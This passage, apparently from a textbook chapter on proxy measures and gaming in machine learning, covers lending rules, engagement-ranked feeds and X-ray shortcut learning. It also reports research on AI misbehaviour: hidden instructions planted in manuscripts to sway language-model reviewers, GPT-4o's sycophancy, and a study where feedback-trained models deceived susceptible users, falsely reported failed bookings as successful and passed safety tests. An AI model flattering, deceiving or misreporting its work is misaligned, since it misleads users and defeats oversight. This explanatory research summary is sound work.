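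Lenders also cannot always choose how much to disclose about their decisions. Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions about them. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns down a consumer's application to state its main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

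These duties require lenders to disclose less than the Nairobi participants were told. An applicant who learns they were refused mainly for a short credit history knows what to change, but not how many points each extra year would add. The experiment compared no information with complete information, so it does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving only reasons. Knowing a few reasons may be enough for some kinds of gaming, such as renting an account history.

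Secrecy can also backfire when applicants respond to out-of-date information. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who faces a long series of applicants and updates the rule along the way. The current rule is secret, but applicants know the earlier ones, much as students know last year's admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of past rules:

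$$\tilde h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + \gamma h_{t-2} + \gamma^2 h_{t-3} + \dots + \gamma^{t-2} h_1}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{t-2}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the rule in round $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how long applicants remember old rules. Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ or by $k_{\text{in}}$, depending on the setting, where $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of different original profiles that applicants can make look the same.

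The second factor arises because pointless gaming hides information. Suppose, with invented figures, that applicants can raise their scores by up to 30 points, last year's cutoff was 680, and this year's secret cutoff is 710. An applicant at 655 raises the score to 680 and is refused. The lender learns less because it cannot tell this applicant from one whose score was really 680. If the lender had published the cutoff, the applicant would have seen that approval was out of reach and stayed at 655.

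The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because applicants respond to earlier rules as well as the latest one. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the latest rule makes up only about a tenth of what they respond to after many rounds. The lender may have to keep a new rule in place for about ten rounds before applicants' behaviour catches up, and it can keep making mistakes in the meantime.

These are worst-case results for an adversarial series of applicants, and they assume that some rule available to the lender would classify everyone correctly. They refute the claim that hiding a rule can only help, but they don't show that it usually hurts. They are compatible with the Nairobi results, because those participants had one week and no earlier rules to study. Shao and colleagues cite work on compromises between secrecy and full disclosure, such as publishing several possible rules without saying which is in use,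 or telling applicants what change would have altered their result.

### Hidden instructions to language-model reviewers

Robust estimation moves weight from features that are easy to fake to features that are hard to fake, so it helps little when the whole input is easy to fake. Academic peer review became an example when some reviewers began to give manuscripts to language models, which are programs that read and write text. In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that researchers at universities in several countries had hidden instructions in their manuscripts for any such model to give a favourable review.

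This is gaming, since the instruction changes the review without changing the research. Adding it takes the author a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the model's weights, so keeping the model secret would not have prevented it. In the two-feature example, the robust weight on texts would fall to zero if texts cost nothing to fake, but a reviewer has to give the manuscript some weight.

Institutions responded mainly by making the practice riskier. A machine-learning conference declared it misconduct, one university promised guidelines on the use of AI, and some authors said they would withdraw their papers. In the terms of the Nairobi model, a penalty makes manipulation less worthwhile if someone is likely to detect it. One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by having a machine do their work.

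*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, an economic model of peer review, gives some theoretical support to the idea that such traps can be useful. In the model, referees can save effort by delegating to an AI that reviews poorly. If they all do so, the reviews become worthless and the system collapses. If there is a moderate chance of detecting hidden instructions, only people with weak papers risk including them. Finding an instruction is then evidence that the paper is weak, and referees have a reason to read some papers themselves. The benefit depends on this moderate chance of detection and on the AI reviews being poor.

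## Feeds and chat assistants trained on users' reactions

Users score social media feeds and chat assistants through their reactions, and training changes the models to get better reactions. This reverses the earlier cases, in which borrowers and phone users changed their behaviour to get a better score from a model. A company can't directly observe whether a post was worth reading or a piece of advice was good, but it records clicks, replies, viewing times and thumbs-up ratings in huge numbers and at almost no cost, so engineers use these as proxies for what users value.

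In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A simple formula of this type gives each post the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. Suppose, with invented figures, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20. An insult to the user's political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. It scores 0.42 and appears first, because the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

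The intended objective is less clear here than in a hospital. Users presumably want posts they will be glad to have read. The company running the platform wants that too, but it also benefits from the time people spend on the site, so a feed can be good for the company even when it serves users badly. Researchers distinguish between revealed preferences (what people do) and stated preferences (what they say they want).

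A feed can get more reactions by changing which of the available posts it shows, or by changing its users so that they react more often or more predictably.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied how Twitter's feed chooses posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed shows what people would have seen if it had depended only on which accounts they followed.

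Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
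| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The personalised feed was also more partisan and contained more hostility towards political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its tweets left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and her co-authors had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms keep the ranking methods that bring people back.

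Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people stayed on the site longer with the personalised feed than with the chronological one. The personalised feed therefore did better on the company's measure, even though people said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. For tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred the personalised feed, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking fails in general.

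These effects are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Participants also rated twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling, and the audit measured their reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and others on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

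The audit could also understate the effect of ranking. If writers learn that anger attracts replies, they may write angrier posts, which then appear in the chronological feed too. A writer who adds insults only to attract replies is gaming the ranking. People are also more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so the algorithm can affect whose posts appear in the chronological feed.

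The researchers did not need access to Twitter's model. The list of ten predicted actions shows that the model took replies into account, but the researchers had to look at actual tweets to learn that ranking by such actions favoured anger, and ask readers whether they minded.

### Changing users to make them easier to predict

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, giving the example of a recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its accuracy by changing its audience, for example by driving away users who are hard to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad, since a collision alarm also changes its own inputs when drivers brake in response.

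Krueger and his co-authors were concerned with training that favours some parameters over others because of their effect on later inputs. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the model does not need a concept of a user. It differs from a failure to foresee a model's influence. If a hospital had relied on the pneumonia model, the model would have changed which patients died, but its training did not favour any parameters because of that change.

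"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes an incentive to change the inputs as present if doing so would improve the model's measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the model to exploit it, even with unlimited data, and revealed if it would. A recommender may therefore behave well only because of a detail of its training method, and a developer who changes the method may remove that protection.

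One of their tests shows how this can happen. In each round, a program guesses two random numbers. Each has an average of zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if the program's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always guesses zero has an average total squared error of 2 per round. One that guesses zero for the first number and just above 0.5 for the second has an average squared error of about 1.25 on the second and, from the next round on, no error on the first. Its total error is therefore lower, even though its guess for the second number is worse.

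Ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce only the error in the current round, so the model learned to guess zero and did not use the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happened to guess above 0.5 had a lower total error, so it was more likely to survive. With large populations, the trick often spread, although the researchers had not changed the loss function.

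A learning algorithm can reveal such an incentive even without selection among copies. In a second test, a program played against its own previous move, choosing each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gave a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raised the reward in the next one. The program's objective counted only the current reward, so it should have defected. But when trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, it kept cooperating in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so the rewards it recorded for cooperating included the benefit of having cooperated the round before.

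Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic increased a simulated user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

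The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by context swapping, which moves each copy of the model to a different simulated environment at every step, so other copies benefit from any change it causes. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender.

The toy recommender shows that a company can't rule out steering by checking that its loss function rewards only accurate prediction. It isn't evidence that any real feed changes its users in this way, because its designers wrote the rule that exposure increases interest. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product, could have a similar effect to population-based training. If a company runs several rankings for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement at the end, it may select a ranking partly for how it changed users in that time.

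### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Chat assistants learn from reactions more directly. After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals for ChatGPT, based on factors such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

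On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported users' complaints. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

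OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and the assistant's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

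OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The ratings plausibly contributed to the flattery, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but the accounts do not show how much.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release had generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Managers weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the model, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

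The A/B test shared a weakness with the training because both relied on whether users liked the responses. A model that had learned to please raters was therefore also likely to do well in the test. The expert testers were useful because they compared the model's behavior with written principles, which discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

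### Models that learned which users to mislead

Complaints about GPT-4o worked because its flattery was obvious and widespread. Some months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on ratings could produce a fault most users would never see.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. In one setting, users asked for help with a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged it. In another, a tool for booking flights failed without the user seeing the error, and users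 gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they trained models from another family, Gemma 2.

Not all users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and his co-authors repeated the first experiment with only 2% of users doing so. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave them harmful encouragement and gave almost everyone else proper advice. This policy earns the best ratings because each group gets the response it rewards. The model still learned to tell the groups apart when the researchers did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

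Such a fault is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model misleads all of them and only them, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 bad ones. A standard test would reveal none if its questions lack the cues that mark a user as susceptible. When Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model.

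To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This improved scores on the safety tests but did little to change the behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

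Reading the model's written reasoning would not have settled the matter either. When the researchers had the model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The study's users were all simulated, and its results depend on users who reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough to produce these results. Companies can check in their own data whether real ratings ever reward harmful conversations.

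*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. The researchers used an automated tool to look for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions they might regret. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations examined. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received thumbs up more often than average.

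This is the most direct evidence here that the proxy can fail with real users. But it covers only people who chose to rate a conversation, and the tool estimated the potential for harm without data on what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also found a few users who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and later regretted it, one of whom said "it wasn't me". Users who gave a thumbs up when they received the draft would have done so before they felt that regret.

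### Flattery after the GPT-4o episode

The problem continued after the withdrawal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average 51% of the models' replies said they were not. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. Reddit users objected that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate set of harmful, deceitful or irresponsible behaviour.

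The final version appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the experiments had 2,405 participants, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to their successors. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy when the study appeared.

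In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a flattering or a non-flattering assistant. The flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the assistant's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would favour the assistant that made people less willing to make amends.

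In another experiment, participants read about an invented conflict. The effects were larger, with a 28% drop in willingness to make amends, but the comparison response matched Reddit's judgment that the person was at fault. The difference therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated the effect of flattery from that of missing criticism by adding a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives and took no side. Among 1,099 participants, a single conversation with a flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or make them less able to see that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral one. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked about willingness to make amends, but it suggests that some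 of the effect attributed to flattery may come from the absence of useful criticism.

Ibrahim and her co-authors also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some had no assistant, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. By the end, people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs replication. If it holds, the flattering assistant changed its users in a way that could make it more attractive to them, since they also became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.

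User complaints are unlikely to reveal an effect like this. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the *Science* study, said in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Participants also found it hard to tell when an assistant was being too agreeable. The researchers detected the harm by randomly assigning people to different assistants and asking them about something other than the assistant.

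### The case for using reactions

Reactions still contain useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement-ranked feed overall. Ratings also come from the people a product is supposed to serve, whereas paid raters or company staff would have to guess what those people want.

Some people prefer a flattering assistant, and a company that overrides this preference is deciding what is good for them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.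 *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that sycophancy can be harmless or even beneficial in some contexts.

This defence is reasonable when a person wants comfort and nobody else is affected. It is much weaker for advice about a quarrel, because the friend who never gets an apology doesn't rate the conversation. It also fails when users can't see what they are rating, as happened with the simulated customers whose flights were never booked.

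### Alternatives to reaction signals

The most obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and made readers happier. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feeds contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

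Many tweets had tied scores because the only possible answers were yes, no and indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's own side. The result is promising, but the researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks. Milli and colleagues describe earlier proposals to use clicks only as far as they predict what people say they value, or to learn from whether people return to the site later.

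OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction addresses regret, since someone who later wishes they had not sent a message can give a lower rating. But the appeal of flattery does not always fade. In the three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering assistant and kept rating it as more helpful than the neutral one, so a satisfaction score collected after three weeks would probably still have favoured it.

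A longer period also gives the model more opportunity to change its users. Krueger and colleagues' simplest programs behaved well because they were trained only on the current round. Selection over longer periods was one of the things that revealed the incentive. Williams and colleagues expect better long-term training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their own training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show this. A company may therefore have to choose between ratings that don't reflect users' later regret and ratings that reward changing what users want.

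OpenAI also proposed letting users choose among several default personalities. This would help people who dislike flattery, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that many others would choose a flattering one.

Developers can test for sycophancy before release without relying on what users like. The Reddit comparison is one such test, and a version of it could have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy to OpenAI. But Williams and colleagues showed that a model trained on ratings can pass a general test and still mislead a minority of users. They suggest examining the model's responses to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which would include the cues that identify susceptible users. Outsiders don't have those conversations, so only the developer can run this check.

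## X-ray classifiers and the limits of explanations

OpenAI's A/B test missed the flattery because it shared a weakness with the training. Tests of medical image classifiers can have the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that misleading clues, like the colour of the basketballs in Lipton's example, often appear in the test data as well as the training data. When a model relies on such a clue, it is called shortcut learning. In a medical image, the clue predicts the diagnosis in the available data but has no medical connection with the disease.

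A model can take many shortcuts when classifying chest X-rays. Hospitals use different scanners, process images differently, and put different left or right markers in the corner of the image. If pneumonia is also far more common at one hospital than another, a model can improve its score by recognising the hospital.

### Pneumonia scores at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers trained neural networks on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai and measured the networks' AUC on images not used in training.

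| Source of training images | Same source | The other of the two | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had the best test score, 0.931, but scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of its advantage came from comparing patients at different hospitals. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the other images came from the NIH. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of these shares:

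$$\text{AUC} = \frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

They then tested the explanation directly by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the difference in rates between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
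|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap between the hospitals' rates widened, the held-out test score rose and the Indiana score fell. A developer who chose among these networks by test score would have picked the worst one for Indiana. Giving the NIH the higher rate also raised the test score and lowered the Indiana score.

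The problem remains even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays from the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

### COVID-19 classifiers and mixed sources

In 2020 many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt typical examples of these networks. Like the original developers, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. A network could therefore label every image correctly by using any systematic difference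 between the sources. The researchers also assembled a second collection from the Valencia region of Spain, hoping that more similar sources would offer fewer shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. When the networks were tested on the collection they had not been trained on, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for one set and from 0.992 to 0.76 for the other. It fell as much for simpler models. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling did not explain the drop. The relation between image and diagnosis had changed because the images came from other hospitals. Nobody had gamed the networks, and their predictions had not affected any patients.

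### How a saliency map works

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its contribution to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares the image $x$ with reference images $x'$, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

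The computer picks a reference image and blends it with the patient's image in proportions set by a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It measures how much the output $f$ would change if pixel $i$ in the blend became slightly brighter, and multiplies that by the pixel's difference in brightness between the patient's image and the reference. It repeats this for many references and blends and averages the results.

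A hypothetical model adds four times the brightness of a marker pixel to the brightness of a lung pixel. The reference image is black, and in the patient's image the marker pixel has a brightness of 1 and the lung pixel 0.5. The marker pixel therefore contributes 4 and the lung pixel 0.5, which together account for the whole difference in output between the two images.

A bright area on the map strongly affected the output, but the map doesn't show which property of the area mattered. A corner might be bright because of a marker, the position of the patient's shoulder or the way the scanner processes edges.

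### What the maps added to outside testing

The COVID-19 maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted side markers, and also arrows, image edges and the tops of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues edited images to test whether such features affected the predictions. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative patient's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

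The drop in AUC on the outside test showed how much worse the networks would do at new hospitals, but not why. The maps suggested causes, and the edited images confirmed two of them, the markers and the position of the shoulders. A hospital could not have used the maps or the edits to predict what AUC to expect.

In the pneumonia study, the maps came from a network trained to recognise the hospital, so they are only indirect evidence about the pneumonia networks. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The maps did pick out a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but covering it would have left many other clues. The researchers found another difference only by looking through the images. The emergency department's scanner came from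 another manufacturer, and its images were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

Outside testing can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their collections, so shortcuts probably raised even the outside scores of 0.70 and 0.76. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A network that detects the drain could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. These X-rays, like the asthma patients' records, include the effects of treatment.

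### Repairs and later findings

One remedy is to train a classifier not to rely on a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) describes a network trained so that its predictions did not depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It performed better than a standard network on X-rays from an outside hospital. However, developers can use this method only against shortcuts they have thought of.

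Better data may improve X-ray classifiers more than new network designs do. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that new designs had made little difference to performance, whereas changing the data had made a large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this. Its detectors for particular image differences, such as sharpness and contrast, could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

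Careful data collection still doesn't guarantee stable performance. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of X-rays to 0.67 on another from the same institution that extended almost a year later. Some shortcuts are also invisible to human experts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

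### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected shortcuts when they drew their maps, because the networks had failed the outside test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion. They deliberately trained faulty networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For each network, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

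They tested saliency maps and two other kinds of post hoc explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "hospital tag". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and used images containing it, saliency maps usually located the tag or the stripes but were less successful with the blur. On images without the cue, the maps did not clearly show that the network relied on it. The maps could also falsely suggest that a network relied on a cue. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps for a network that ignored tags resembled a map highlighting only the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical.

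Next, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers had warned a randomly chosen group about possible false cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
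|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. The table is slightly more encouraging, since even without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. But they still gave the faulty model a 3, which would not stop a hospital from using it. Only people who received both a warning and concept scores rated it 2.

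The cues were artificial, and the participants judged dog breeds, so doctors examining X-rays might do better or worse. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may reveal unknown cues.

Two more recent papers give further reasons for caution. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image brightness, and concludes that explanations reflect how prominent a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. This could account for false alarms about a conspicuous tag. The paper did not test people, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments that did, including one with a classifier biased by the photographs of huskies and wolves it was trained on. Participants studied five examples with or without explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers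 for seven new images. Those shown a heat map that did not depend on the classifier predicted its answers less well than those shown no explanation. The test measured how well people could predict a classifier's answers, not whether they would discover an unknown fault, which is harder to score.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

People can also miss a model's mistakes when they see the model itself, so faulty explanations are not the only obstacle. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference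 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged 12 apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. People who saw a model's weights were also less likely to correct its mistakes on the last two apartments.

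The later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted participants. When a message flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Participants who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better when they had estimated the price before seeing the model. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see a prediction.

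These participants were lay people making one estimate after another, only a few of them for unusual cases, whereas the doctors who questioned the asthma rule were experts examining a whole model for faults. The experiments are therefore better evidence about using a transparent model in daily work than about auditing one before it is used.

### Rudin's case for transparent models

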